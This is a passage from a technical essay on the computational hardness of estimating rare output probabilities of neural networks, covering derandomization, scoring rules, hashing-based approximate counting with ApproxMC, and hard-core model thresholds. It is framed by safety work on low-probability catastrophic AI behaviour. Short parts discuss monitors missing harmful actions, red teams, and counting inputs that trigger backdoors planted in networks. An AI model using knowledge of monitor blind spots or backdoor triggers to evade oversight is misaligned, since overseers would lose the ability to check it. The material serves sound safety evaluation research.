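If the original network flags $C$ of its $2^n$ inputs, the combined network flags $C^k$ of its $2^{kn}$ inputs, so its output probability is $p^k$. Taking the $k$-th root turns an estimate of $p^k$ within a factor $c$ into an estimate of $p$ within a factor $c^{1/k}$. With 70 copies, a factor of 2 becomes $2^{1/70} \approx 1.01$. A thousandfold error falls to the same 1% with about 700 copies. The combined network is only $k$ times as large, plus one unit, so an efficient method with a large multiplicative error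 would give an efficient method with a small one.

The hardness argument relied on telling zero from non-zero, but the trick also shows that the problem stays NP-hard when $p$ is promised to be non-zero. We can add one input bit to a formula network so that when the bit is 0 the network evaluates the formula, and when it is 1 the network flags only the input whose other bits are all 1. The total count is then one more than the number of satisfying assignments, so it is 1 if the formula is unsatisfiable and at least 2 otherwise. With $k$ copies of this network, the count is 1 or at least $2^k$. A method accurate within a factor of a thousand would therefore separate the two cases once $k$ reached 20.

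Copying doesn't turn an approximation into an exact count, because telling a count of $2^{n-1}$ from $2^{n-1} + 1$ would require exponentially many copies in $n$. Multiplicative approximation could therefore be easier than exact counting, and it seems to be, since a hashing-based method achieves it with an NP oracle.

With additive error, the trick makes the estimate less informative. For $p = 5/8$, the probability that 70 copies all output 1 is about $5 \times 10^{-15}$, so zero is an excellent additive estimate of it. If the combined network instead outputs 1 when at least one copy does, a rare output becomes common. But this requires about $1/p$ copies, so one run of the combined network takes as much computation as the sampling it replaces.

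### Whether sampling needs randomness

Real tests use numbers that look random but come from a deterministic program. Nobody has proved that such numbers are good enough for every network. The theoretical question is whether a deterministic, polynomial-time algorithm can estimate any circuit's acceptance probability (the fraction of its inputs on which it outputs 1) to within, say, $\pm 0.1$.

BPP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a randomised polynomial-time algorithm answers correctly with probability at least $2/3$ on every instance. For a fixed instance, the algorithm is a circuit whose inputs are its coin flips. The circuit accepts with probability at least $2/3$ if the answer is yes and at most $1/3$ if it is no. An estimate of this probability within $\pm 0.1$ is enough to distinguish the two cases, so an efficient deterministic algorithm for computing such estimates would prove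 P = BPP, meaning that efficient algorithms never need randomness to solve yes-or-no problems.

The converse, that P = BPP would make deterministic additive estimation possible, is less clear, because a BPP algorithm never accepts with probability near $1/2$, whereas an arbitrary circuit may. Kabanets, Rackoff and Cook, in *Efficiently approximable real-valued functions*, constructed an oracle relative to which P = BPP holds but deterministic algorithms can't match randomised ones at additive estimation. Deterministic additive estimation corresponds more closely to prBPP = prP, a version of P = BPP for problems that come with a promise about their inputs, here that the acceptance probability isn't too near the cutoff. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory for Probabilistic Polynomial-Time Reasoning*, call the question of whether prBPP = prP the central one in derandomization, the study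 of removing randomness from algorithms.

Most theorists expect the answer to be yes. Russell Impagliazzo and Avi Wigderson proved that if some problem solvable in time $2^{O(n)}$ needs circuits of size $2^{\Omega(n)}$, then a deterministic algorithm can simulate any randomised one with only a polynomial slowdown. The construction uses a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random string, the seed, into a long string that small circuits can't distinguish from random. If the seed has $O(\log n)$ bits, there are polynomially many seeds, so a deterministic algorithm can try them all and average the results.

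But a polynomial slowdown can be too much when the event of interest is rare. *Pseudorandomness when the odds are against you* (Artemenko, Impagliazzo and colleagues, 2016) discusses algorithms for NP-complete problems that succeed with exponentially small probability and compensate by repetition. Their running time is already exponential, so squaring it would wipe out their advantage over brute force. Removing the randomness from sampling also leaves its additive error in place, because an average over $S$ seeds is a multiple of $1/S$. With fewer than a billion seeds, the smallest non-zero answer is above $10^{-9}$.

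In October 2026 OpenAI proved a related conjecture, L = BPL. L is the class of problems that a deterministic algorithm can solve using memory proportional to the logarithm of the input's length, and BPL is the randomised version. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) describes the result as a full derandomization of randomised log space. OpenAI followed it with a proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs (Computational Complexity, *Complexity and Lean*, 2026). Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, calls L = BPL one of the great derandomization conjectures "short of P=BPP".

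The proof concerns memory more than time. Noam Nisan had already shown in the 1990s how to solve every BPL problem deterministically in polynomial time, using memory proportional to the square of the logarithm of the input length. Katz (2008) presents this result in the lecture notes *Space-Bounded Derandomization*. BPL is also far easier to derandomize than the general case because its algorithms have restricted access to random bits. Hoza (2022) explains in *Recent Progress on Derandomizing Space-Bounded Computation* that a BPL algorithm reads each random bit only once and must use memory to remember it.

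When a program reads its inputs once and keeps little memory, we can calculate the probability of even a very rare output exactly. Consider a program that reads 100 fair random bits in order and outputs 1 if at least 90 of them are ones. It only needs to store the running count, which has 101 possible values. We start with probability 1 on a count of zero and update the probabilities of the counts after each bit. After about ten thousand small steps, we have the exact probability that the program outputs 1. It is roughly $1.5 \times 10^{-17}$, which is too small to estimate with any feasible number of runs.

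An ordinary neural network doesn't fit this pattern, because many units read the same input and each layer passes on far more than a running count. If programs may reread their random bits, Hoza considers good pseudorandom generators for them out of reach for now, since they would imply lower bounds that nobody can prove. L = BPL therefore doesn't give a deterministic replacement for sampling on general networks, and P = BPP remains a separate problem.

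### Error measures between the extremes

For rare outputs, bounding the additive error is too weak a requirement and bounding the multiplicative error is too strong. One compromise is to assume a gap in the possible values of $p$. Suppose we know that $p$ is either above $10^{-6}$ or below $10^{-12}$. Five million runs are enough to tell which. If $p$ is above $10^{-6}$, the chance of no hits is under 1%, and if it is below $10^{-12}$, the chance of any hit is at most about one in 200,000. ARC expects a system that sometimes chooses catastrophe to do so vastly more often than a harmless system causes one by mistake, which amounts to a gap of this kind. The gap lowers the precision we need, but the number of runs still grows as one over the upper threshold. If that threshold is $2^{-n}$, the problem is NP-hard again.

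Another option is to compare the error with the variance of a single run. For a yes-or-no output the variance is $p(1-p)$, and the mean squared error of $N$ samples is $p(1-p)/N$. ARC's matching sampling principle, its claim that an estimator working from the weights can do at least as well as sampling with the same compute, uses this standard. It adapts to the network better than a fixed $\varepsilon$ does, but it is also weak for rare outputs. Always answering zero has squared error $p^2$, which is smaller than $p(1-p)/N$ whenever $p$ is below $1/(N+1)$. For $p = 10^{-9}$ and 100,000 runs, the standard error of sampling is $10^{-7}$, while answering zero is off by only $10^{-9}$.

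Researchers who compare estimators against known probabilities need a score for each estimate. Wu and Hilton mainly used the Itakura–Saito loss. For a true probability $p$ and an estimate $a$, it is

$$\frac{p}{a} - \ln\frac{p}{a} - 1.$$

It depends only on the ratio between the estimate and the true probability, so it treats a tenfold underestimate of $10^{-5}$ the same as a tenfold underestimate of $10^{-9}$. It is also infinite when the estimate is zero, which their methods often returned. To avoid this, they fitted a transformation $ax^c + b$ to each method's outputs, which requires knowing the true probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, published in 2026, objects that nobody would have those probabilities in real use.

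That paper proposes a family of scores called the Shifted-Power Bregman loss. The loss integrates the distance $|t - p|$, weighted by $(t + s)^{-\alpha}$, over the probabilities $t$ between the estimate and the true probability $p$. The small shift $s$ keeps the loss finite at zero. The exponent $\alpha$ sets the balance between errors in the two directions, and values above $1.5$ penalize underestimates more than overestimates. With no shift, $\alpha = 0$ gives the squared error (up to a constant factor) and $\alpha = 2$ gives the Itakura–Saito loss. The table below compares the scores for a true probability of $10^{-9}$, with $\alpha = 2$ and $s = 10^{-12}$ in the last column.

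| Estimate | Squared error | Squared error in $\log_{10} p$ | Itakura–Saito | Shifted-Power Bregman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0$ | $1.0 \times 10^{-18}$ | infinite | infinite | 993 |
| $10^{-10}$ | $8.1 \times 10^{-19}$ | 1 | 6.7 | 6.6 |
| $10^{-8}$ | $8.1 \times 10^{-17}$ | 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Under squared error, the useless answer 0 scores far better than an estimate that is ten times too high. Squared error in $\log p$ avoids this problem, but it isn't a proper scoring rule, meaning one under which an uncertain estimator does best by reporting its expected value of $p$. Suppose the evidence makes $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-10}$ equally likely. The expected value is about $5 \times 10^{-7}$, or 500 expected failures in a billion queries. The estimate that minimises the expected squared error in $\log p$ is $10^{-8}$, which corresponds to only 10 failures.

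The choice of score can also change which method does best. In the 2026 paper's tests on small transformers, splitting did better than an older method under scores that penalize overestimates and underestimates about equally, though the two nearly tied on the two-layer model. The older method, which treats two components of the network's internal activity as independent, tended to overestimate, so it could do better under scores that penalize underestimates heavily. An auditor who fears missing a catastrophe might reasonably prefer it, but a method that always overestimates can't show that a safe system is safe.

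### Conditioning on a rare event

A small additive error is easy to achieve when estimating the probability of an output, but not when estimating a probability conditional on a rare event. Suppose a safety team wants to know how often a monitor misses a harmful action, given that one occurs. Only runs with a harmful action count toward this estimate. If harmful actions have probability $10^{-9}$, the team needs about $1.8 \times 10^{13}$ runs to collect the 18,400 harmful actions required for an error of $\pm 0.01$.

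Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that this difficulty is not limited to sampling. They studied Bayesian networks, which specify the probability of each uncertain quantity in terms of a few others. For example, a doctor might use a network linking diseases to symptoms to find the probability of a disease given the symptoms observed. Without observations, we can simulate the network from causes to effects and estimate the probability of any event by counting how often it occurs. Dagum and Luby showed that once we condition on observations, estimating a probability within any fixed additive error below $1/2$ is NP-hard.

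A formula with $n$ variables shows why. Flip $n$ fair coins to choose an assignment $x$, one more coin $b$, and ten spare coins. Let $E$ be the event that either $b = 1$ and $x$ satisfies the formula, or $b = 0$ and all the other coins come up 1. If the formula has $C$ satisfying assignments, $E$ contains $1024\,C$ outcomes with $b = 1$, since the spare coins are free in that case, and a single outcome with $b = 0$. Therefore

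$$\Pr[b = 1 \mid E] = \frac{1024\,C}{1024\,C + 1}.$$

This is 0 if the formula is unsatisfiable and above $0.999$ if it has even one satisfying assignment, so an estimate within $\pm 0.49$ would determine whether the formula is satisfiable. Sampling can't give that estimate when satisfying assignments are rare, because almost every run falls outside $E$.

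## Approximate counting with an NP oracle

Estimating an output probability within a fixed factor is NP-hard for networks in general, but not much harder than that. Stockmeyer (1983) proved in *The Complexity of Approximate Counting* that a randomised polynomial-time algorithm with an NP oracle can approximate any count in #P within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$. This holds for any $\varepsilon > 0$, and the running time grows polynomially with $1/\varepsilon$. A tester with an oracle that finds a flagged input whenever one exists could therefore also estimate how many there are.

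### Between NP and exact counting

The theorem puts approximate counting well below exact counting in difficulty. By Toda's theorem, an oracle for exact counting would be enough to solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy efficiently. Trevisan (2010) explains in his lecture notes *Counting Problems* that approximate counting needs only the third level of that hierarchy. If exact counting were no harder than approximate counting, the hierarchy would collapse to its third level, but most theorists expect the levels to be distinct.

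According to *Beyond NP* (Fortnow, 2005), Stockmeyer also gave a deterministic version, which needs an oracle for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. If P = NP, every level of the hierarchy equals P, so this version would run in polynomial time without an oracle. Approximate counting would then be efficient, though exact counting might not be.

The theorem about counts also covers output probabilities under most input distributions of interest. If an efficient program turns random bits into inputs, we can treat the program and the network as one larger network and count the strings of random bits that produce a flagged input.

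### Halving the flagged inputs

The algorithm uses random parity constraints. To make one, the tester flips a coin for each input bit to decide whether to include it, then flips one more coin to decide whether the sum of the included bits must be even or odd. Each input satisfies the constraint with probability $1/2$, so the constraint removes about half of the flagged inputs.

The three-clause formula has 20 satisfying assignments. Adding the constraint "$x_1 + x_2$ is even" leaves 10 of them, and doubling that gives the correct count. Adding "$x_1 + x_3 + x_4$ is odd" instead leaves 8, and doubling that gives 16, which is 20% too low.

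The method becomes useful when there are too many flagged inputs to list. Suppose a network with 40 input bits flags $2^{17} = 131{,}072$ inputs, so that $p = 2^{-23}$, or about $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$. Ten constraints leave $2^{17}/2^{10} = 128$ flagged inputs on average. The tester queries the oracle for a flagged input that satisfies all ten constraints, excludes that input, and repeats until the oracle finds no more. She then multiplies the number of inputs she has listed by $2^{10}$ to estimate the total. Listing 128 gives the correct total of 131,072, while listing 120 gives 122,880, which is about 6% too low.

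She doesn't know in advance that ten is the right number of constraints. She can set a limit, say 200, and add constraints until fewer flagged inputs than that remain. Whether at least 200 remain is an NP question, because a list of 200 is a short proof. She can save time by trying 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 constraints first and then narrowing the range. If the network flags fewer than 200 inputs before she adds any constraints, she can list them all and get the exact count.

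Trevisan uses a variant that is easier to analyse. For each $k \geq 6$, he adds $k-5$ constraints and asks whether at least 48 solutions remain. The expected number remaining is at least 64 if the true count is at least $2^{k+1}$, and below 32 if the true count is below $2^k$. The answer is yes in the first case and no in the second, each with probability at least $3/4$. Repeating each test and taking the majority answer makes errors unlikely. The first $k$ for which the answer is no gives the count within a factor of 2, and the copying trick reduces that factor to $1+\varepsilon$.

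### Why pairwise independence is enough

Two different inputs differ in at least one bit. A constraint includes that bit with probability 1/2, and whether it does determines whether the two inputs have equal or opposite parity. Learning that one input satisfies the constraint therefore gives no information about whether the other does.

This independence holds for pairs but not for larger groups. If 000, 011 and 101 all satisfy a parity constraint, then 110 must satisfy it too, because it is the bitwise sum of the other three.

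Let $S$ be the set of flagged inputs and $X$ the number that remain after $m$ constraints. Write $X$ as a sum of terms $X_i$, one for each flagged input, where $X_i$ is 1 if that input remains and 0 if not. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(X) = \sum_i \mathrm{Var}(X_i) + \sum_{i \ne j} \mathrm{Cov}(X_i, X_j).$$

The formula involves only single inputs and pairs. Pairwise independence makes every covariance zero, and each $X_i$ has variance at most $2^{-m}$, so the variance of $X$ is at most its mean $\mu = |S|/2^m$. Chebyshev's inequality then gives

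$$\Pr\big[\,|X - \mu| \ge \varepsilon\mu\,\big] \le \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 \mu}.$$

With $\mu = 128$, the estimate is off by 25% or more with probability at most $1/8$. This bound depends only on $\mu$, the number of flagged inputs we expect to remain, so it is the same whether the probability being estimated is $2^{-23}$ or $2^{-300}$.

A fully independent choice would require a separate set of coin flips for each of the $2^{40}$ inputs, and no short formula could describe the result to a solver. Ten parity constraints take only 410 coin flips. However, Chebyshev's bound shrinks slowly as $\mu$ grows, so repeating the procedure with new constraints and taking the median takes less computation than increasing $\mu$. The median of nine runs can be off by 25% or more only if at least five of the runs are, and the probability of that is below 0.3%.

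### The cost compared with sampling

Sampling needs about 128 hits for the same relative error, which at $p = 2^{-23}$ takes about $2^{30}$ runs, or a billion. Listing the flagged inputs that remain after ten constraints takes about 129 oracle calls, plus the calls needed to find the right number of constraints. If the network had 400 input bits and still flagged $2^{17}$ inputs, sampling would take about $2^{390}$ runs, while listing the remaining inputs would still take about 129 calls.

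But in practice, each oracle call takes computation. A solver that tried all $2^{40}$ inputs would need a thousand times as many runs for one call as sampling needs for the whole estimate. The method saves computation only when the solver can exploit the network's structure.

The parity constraints also make the solver's work harder. A random constraint on 40 bits includes about 20 of them, and expressing a 20-bit constraint as ordinary clauses without extra variables takes $2^{19}$, or 524,288, clauses. The solver also can't infer any bit from the constraint until all the other included bits have values. Modern counters therefore use solvers that handle parity constraints separately, with Gaussian elimination.

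### ApproxMC

Stockmeyer's algorithm had no practical implementation until the 2000s because solvers were not good enough, according to Yang and Meel (2023), in *Rounding Meets Approximate Model Counting*. Supratik Chakraborty, Kuldeep Meel and Moshe Vardi then produced a version that scaled to large formulas, called ApproxMC, in *A Scalable Approximate Model Counter* (2013). For a formula with $|S|$ solutions, ApproxMC returns a number $c$ such that

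$$\Pr\left[\frac{|S|}{1+\varepsilon} \le c \le (1+\varepsilon)\,|S|\right] \ge 1 - \delta.$$

ApproxMC's Python interface, *pyapproxmc* on PyPI, defaults to $\varepsilon = 0.8$ and $\delta = 0.2$. With these settings, the estimate is within a factor of 1.8 of the true count at least 80% of the time, and ApproxMC's formula limits the final list to about 72 solutions.

Most later versions reduce the number or difficulty of solver calls. ApproxMC2 reduced the number of calls from linear to logarithmic in the number of variables (*Constrained Counting and Sampling*, 2018). The third and fourth versions improved how the solver handles parity constraints. *Sparse Hashing for Scalable Approximate Model Counting* (2020) introduced ApproxMC5, whose constraints include fewer variables.

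Yang and Meel reduced the number of repetitions in ApproxMC6. The median is too high or too low only if at least half of the runs err in that direction. ApproxMC6 rounds the result of each run in a way that lowers the proven chance of an error in either direction. With $\varepsilon = 0.8$, the number of runs fell from 21 to 5 for $\delta = 0.1$, and from 117 to 19 for $\delta = 0.001$. On 1,890 test formulas, ApproxMC6 solved 204 more than ApproxMC4 and was four times as fast.

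Pote, Meel and Yang (2025), in *Towards Real-Time Approximate Counting*, went further by giving up precision. Their ApproxMC7 looks for the largest number of constraints that still leaves at least one solution, and multiplies 2 to that power by a constant. In the 40-bit example, the number of constraints would be around 17. Each attempt takes one solver call, and ApproxMC7 doesn't list the remaining solutions. For a formula with about 13,000 variables and $\varepsilon = 13$, it needs 17 solver calls where ApproxMC needs 336. It solved 271 more of 2,247 test formulas than ApproxMC6 and ran twice as fast.

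An error factor of 14 may be good enough for rare outputs. For $p = 2^{-23}$, the estimate could be anywhere between about $8 \times 10^{-9}$ and $1.7 \times 10^{-6}$. If we know that $p$ is either above $10^{-6}$ or below $10^{-12}$, as in the earlier example of a gap, we can easily tell which from such an estimate. ApproxMC7's guarantee only holds for $\varepsilon > 1$, so it can't replace the earlier versions when the tester wants more precision.

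Exact counters have improved so much that they often outperform approximate ones, according to *Model Counting* (Marquis, Hashimoto and Fichte, 2026), the report of a specialist meeting in February 2026. Approximate counters still do well when the formula has many auxiliary variables and we only want to count the settings of the others. Formulas that describe neural networks are of this kind, because every internal unit adds auxiliary variables whose values follow from the input.

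*Algebraic Diversity of Switching Functions* (2026) studies how much the basic method's estimate varies for particular choices of constraints. The variation depends on how strongly the solutions correlate with the chosen parities and their combinations. For example, if $x_1 + x_2$ were even in every solution, a constraint on that sum would remove either none of the solutions or all of them. Such cases are rare when the constraints are chosen at random, and taking the median limits their effect.

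### Counting the inputs of binarized networks

*Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) used ApproxMC to count inputs of neural networks. The paper's tool, NPAQ, works on binarized networks, in which every weight is 1 or −1 and every unit outputs a single bit. Such a network translates into a logical formula whose size is proportional to the network's.

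The NPAQ evaluation used 84 trained networks with between 6,280 and 51,410 parameters. Some classified handwritten digits, shrunk to 10 by 10 black-and-white pixels, and others predicted people's incomes from 66 bits of census data. NPAQ solved 97.1% of 1,056 counting problems about these networks within 24 hours each, using the default $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. The largest formulas had about 3.5 million variables. Of the 31 problems it did not solve in time, 27 involved the largest of the four network designs.

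The running time hardly depended on how many inputs satisfied the property. This is the main advantage over sampling, which takes longer the rarer the output is. On three formulas from the census data, reducing $\varepsilon$ from $0.8$ to $0.1$ multiplied the running time by 16 but changed the counts by only about 10%, so the default estimates were probably much more accurate than guaranteed.

Some of the questions concerned networks trained to give an attacker's chosen answer whenever an image contained a certain pattern of pixels. Fixing the pattern left 96 pixels free, and NPAQ estimated how many of the $2^{96}$ possible images triggered the attack. The resulting success rate could differ significantly from the rate on test images, which isn't surprising because NPAQ weights all $2^{96}$ images equally and almost none of them look like digits. One could count realistic images instead by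 adding an image-generating network to the formula, but this would make it much larger.

Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, built a counter whose solver handles the units of a binarized network without breaking them into clauses. They tested it on 960 problems from NPAQ's benchmark, which involve counting the slightly altered inputs that a network misclassifies. With a limit of 5,000 seconds per problem, the new counter solved 868, compared with 770 for ApproxMC and 424 for the exact counter Ganak.

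A second version also produces certificates that a separate program can check. A certificate contains the solutions the counter listed and the information needed to prove that it missed none. This version answered 832 questions, and the checker confirmed 827, compared with 41 for the older certified counter. The checker can't rule out an unlucky choice of random constraints, but it can catch programming errors, which Marquis and colleagues describe as still quite common in counters. Yang and colleagues found one in their own solver this way.

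These networks are tiny compared with modern language models, which have billions of weights that are not restricted to 1 and −1. *Approximate SMT Counting Beyond Discrete Domains* (2025) extends the hashing method to formulas that can include continuous variables, which removes one obstacle but does not solve the problem of size.

### From finding bad inputs to counting them

A tester who can find flagged inputs needs, in theory, only polynomially many more searches to count them, but those searches can be considerably harder in practice. For each of 960 questions, Yang and colleagues' solver determined within 75 seconds whether any misclassified input existed. Their counter, which uses the same solver, left 92 of those questions unanswered after 5,000 seconds.

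An NP oracle is also much more powerful than a red team, a group of testers who search for inputs that break a system's safeguards. For any parity constraints we choose, the oracle can find a flagged input that satisfies them or establish that none exists. A red team that keeps finding variations on one trick learns little about how many other flagged inputs there are.

If every clause of a formula has only two literals, an efficient algorithm can find a satisfying assignment whenever one exists. Trevisan notes that approximating the number of satisfying assignments is still NP-hard for these formulas. The hashing method doesn't help because it adds parity constraints, and the efficient algorithm doesn't work on formulas with those constraints.

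A search method that misses some flagged inputs but never reports a false one can still give a lower bound on their number. It finds at most as many flagged inputs as satisfy the constraints, so the scaled-up number is unlikely to be far above the true count. However, showing that a system is safe requires an upper bound.

Counting also lets us sample the flagged inputs. Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani (1986), in *Random generation of combinatorial structures from a uniform distribution*, showed that for a broad class of problems, approximate counting and nearly uniform sampling of solutions are equally hard, up to a polynomial factor. In the three-clause formula, 12 of the 20 satisfying assignments have $x_1 = 1$. To sample a satisfying assignment, we set $x_1$ to 1 with probability $12/20$, count again with $x_1$ fixed, choose $x_2$ the same way, and so on. Sampling also lets us count. If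 60% of samples have $x_1 = 1$ and we know there are 12 such assignments, the total must be about $12/0.6 = 20$. To find the 12, we fix $x_1 = 1$ and repeat with the next variable.

A safety team with an NP oracle could therefore get a representative sample of a network's failures instead of only the ones easiest to find.

### Estimating without finding

ARC hopes to use a network's weights to estimate the probability of a dangerous output, even if nobody can find an input that produces it. No efficient method can do this with bounded multiplicative error for every network unless finding such inputs is also easy. Such an estimate shows whether any flagged input exists, so it can replace the NP oracle in the bit-by-bit search described earlier. For a network with 40-bit inputs, the tester can find a flagged input with 41 estimates.

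If the network flags only passwords whose hash equals a stored value, this search finds a working password. Baluta and colleagues note that restricting the estimator to binarized networks doesn't help, because the counts for these networks are as hard to approximate as those for logical formulas.

The problem remains even if the estimator can ignore extremely small probabilities. Suppose it is accurate to within 1% for every probability above $10^{-9}$ and never mistakes a probability below that threshold for one above it. Take a network that flags a fraction $2 \times 10^{-9}$ of its 40-bit inputs. For each bit in turn, the tester estimates the probability of a flag with the bit set to 0 and to 1, and keeps the value with the higher estimate. Even if the estimator's errors make her choose the wrong value every time, the fraction of remaining inputs that are flagged falls by only about 1%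 per bit, so it never drops below two-thirds of its starting value. After she sets the last bit, one input remains, and it must be flagged.

She has used 80 estimates, while trying random inputs would take about 500 million runs on average. An estimator that took much less compute than sampling would therefore also let her find bad inputs much faster.

Both arguments require the estimator to work on versions of the network with some input bits fixed. An estimator that only works on certain networks and input distributions may not allow such a search. Suppose a network flags a 300-bit input if a good 256-bit hash of it equals a stored value. If the hash behaves like a random function, the number of flagged inputs almost certainly differs from $2^{44}$ by only a tiny fraction. We can then estimate the output probability very accurately as $2^{-256}$, although nobody can find a flagged input.

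The bit-by-bit search fails here because the estimate is $2^{-256}$ whichever value the tester gives the next bit. Once she has fixed 44 bits, the expected number of flagged inputs is 1 and the true number is zero with probability about 37%, so the estimate is no longer reliable within any factor.

The estimate of $2^{-256}$ also depends on the assumption that the hash has no relevant structure. If its designer had secretly arranged for one input in a thousand to produce the stored value, the true probability would be $10^{-3}$, but the same calculation would still give $2^{-256}$.

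## Partition functions: where approximation turns from easy to hard

The hardness results so far apply to networks in general. For some narrower families of counting problems, theorists know almost exactly which cases an efficient algorithm can approximate without an oracle. The best-understood family comes from statistical physics, where a single number separates the easy cases from the hard.

### The hard-core model

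An independent set in a graph is a set of vertices, no two of which share an edge. The hard-core model, which describes gas particles that can't overlap, gives each independent set $I$ the weight $\lambda^{|I|}$. Here $|I|$ is the number of vertices in the set and $\lambda$ is a positive constant, so a large $\lambda$ favours large sets. The partition function is the sum of all the weights:

$$Z = \sum_{I} \lambda^{|I|}.$$

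Dividing a set's weight by $Z$ gives its probability. For four vertices in a ring, the independent sets are the empty set, the four single vertices and the two opposite pairs, so $Z = 1 + 4\lambda + 2\lambda^2$. If $\lambda = 1$, every set has weight 1, so $Z$ is the number of sets, here 7.

$Z$ is also an output probability, up to a factor that is easy to compute. Suppose each of $n$ vertices is chosen independently with probability $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, and a network outputs 1 if no edge has both ends chosen. The network can check this with one unit per edge, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_u + x_v - 1)$. It outputs 1 with probability $Z/(1+\lambda)^n$, which is $7/16$ for the ring with $\lambda = 1$. In larger graphs this output can be rare. For example, if 200 vertices can be split into 100 pairs with an edge joining each pair, the probability at $\lambda = 1$ is at most $(3/4)^{100}$, or about $3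 \times 10^{-13}$, whatever other edges the graph has.

Finding a flagged input is trivial here, because the network always flags the empty set. The probability is never zero, so the earlier argument about telling zero from non-zero doesn't apply, and any hardness must have another source. The network checks a formula with one clause $(\neg x_u \vee \neg x_v)$ per edge. Trevisan observed that the number of satisfying assignments can be hard to approximate even when every clause has two literals. This observation covers the formulas here, but the hardness depends on how many clauses share a variable.

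### The threshold

Suppose no vertex has more than $\Delta$ neighbours. The threshold is

$$\lambda_c(\Delta) = \frac{(\Delta-1)^{\Delta-1}}{(\Delta-2)^{\Delta}}.$$

For any fixed $\Delta$ and any $\lambda$ below $\lambda_c$, an efficient algorithm approximates $Z$ within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$. Above $\lambda_c$, no efficient algorithm can do this for every such graph unless NP = RP, which would mean that every NP problem has an efficient randomised algorithm.

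The threshold is $4$ for $\Delta = 3$, $27/16$ for $\Delta = 4$, $256/243$ for $\Delta = 5$ and $3125/4096$ for $\Delta = 6$. Because it drops below 1 between degrees 5 and 6, we can approximate the plain number of independent sets when every vertex has at most five neighbours, but approximating it becomes NP-hard once vertices can have six. Exact counting is already #P-hard at degree 3.

Physicists knew this number as the point of a phase transition on an infinite tree long before anyone connected it with running times. In 2002, Dyer, Frieze and Jerrum wrote that "one might even rashly conjecture (though we shall not do so)" that the two thresholds coincide (quoted in Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Rapid Mixing at the Uniqueness Threshold*).

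### Below the threshold, distant vertices stop mattering

Consider a tree in which every vertex has $b = \Delta - 1$ children. Let $R$ be the odds that a vertex is in the set, taking into account only the part of the tree below it. A vertex can be in the set only if all its children are out, and a child with odds $R$ is out with probability $1/(1+R)$. The parent's odds are therefore

$$R' = \frac{\lambda}{(1+R)^b}.$$

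If the children's odds all rise by 1%, the parent's odds fall by about $bR/(1+R)$ percent. When this factor is below 1 at the point where $R' = R$, the influence of a distant level shrinks at every step toward the root, and the root's odds settle at the same value whatever the odds at that level. Setting the factor equal to 1 gives $R = 1/(\Delta-2)$, and solving $R = \lambda/(1+R)^b$ for $\lambda$ gives exactly $\lambda_c(\Delta)$.

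*Counting independent sets up to the tree threshold* (Weitz, 2006) proved that influence dies out in any graph of maximum degree $\Delta$ at least as fast as in the regular tree of that degree, and turned the proof into an algorithm. The algorithm finds $Z$ from the probability of the empty set, which is $1/Z$. In the ring with $\lambda = 1$, the first vertex is out of the set with probability $5/7$. Given that all earlier vertices are out, the second, third and fourth are out with probabilities $3/5$, $2/3$ and $1/2$. The product of the four probabilities is $1/7$, so $Z = 7$.

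To find each of these probabilities in a large graph, the algorithm builds a tree of the walks that start at the vertex and never revisit a vertex. Where a walk would close a cycle, a simple rule fixes the last vertex as in or out. The root of this tree is in the set with exactly the same probability as the original vertex. The full tree can be exponentially large, but below the threshold the algorithm can cut it off at a depth proportional to $\log n$, because anything further down hardly affects the root. The algorithm returns guaranteed lower and upper bounds on $Z$.

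Weitz's bound on the running time grows as $n^{1 + \ln b/\alpha}$, where influence shrinks by a factor of $e^{-\alpha}$ per step. For plain counting, the bound gives the following values.

| Maximum degree | Influence factor per step at $\lambda = 1$ | Exponent of $n$ in the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.64 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 71 |
| 6 | 1.11 | no bound |

An algorithm with running time $n^{71}$ is polynomial-time but impractical. Glauber dynamics, a different kind of random sampling, is much faster. It starts from any independent set and repeatedly picks a vertex at random. If a neighbour is in the set, the vertex stays out. Otherwise, the updated set includes it with probability $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. After enough steps, called the mixing time, the set is close to a random draw from the hard-core model. The Jerrum–Valiant–Vazirani method uses such draws to estimate $Z$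 by fixing one variable at a time.

For years nobody could prove that this process was fast all the way up to the threshold. Anari, Liu and Oveis Gharan introduced the method that made this possible in *Spectral Independence in High-Dimensional Expanders and Applications to the Hardcore Model* (2020). They defined a matrix of each vertex's influence on every other and showed that a bound on its largest eigenvalue implies fast mixing. Later work improved the bound on the mixing time to order $n \log n$ below the threshold.

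### Above the threshold, a graph can encode a hard problem

In the infinite tree where every vertex has six neighbours, the influence factor at $\lambda = 1$ is above 1, so the odds no longer settle at one value. Vertices on alternate levels are in the set with probability about 41%, and those on the levels between with probability about 4%. A distant boundary determines which levels have the higher probability.

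In a large random bipartite graph of degree 6, every edge joins a left vertex to a right vertex, and the graph looks like this tree around almost every vertex. A typical independent set contains about 41% of one side and 4% of the other. Sets that contain roughly equal shares of both sides have exponentially small total probability, so Glauber dynamics takes exponentially long to move from a set mostly on the left to one mostly on the right.

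Sly (2010), in *Computational Transition at the Uniqueness Threshold*, used the two arrangements to store one bit per graph in a reduction from Max-Cut, the NP-hard problem of splitting a graph's vertices into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. The reduction replaces each vertex of the Max-Cut graph with a random bipartite graph. For each edge, it adds many links between the left sides of the two corresponding bipartite graphs, and many between their right sides. If the same side is crowded in both, the links join crowded sides, which rules out many independent sets. At degree 6 and $\lambda = 1$, one left link and one right link together favour opposite arrangements by a factor of about 1.16, and a hundred such pairs favour them by a factor of about three million.

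With enough links, almost all the weight in $Z$ comes from arrangements that correspond to the largest cuts, so approximating $Z$ would solve Max-Cut.

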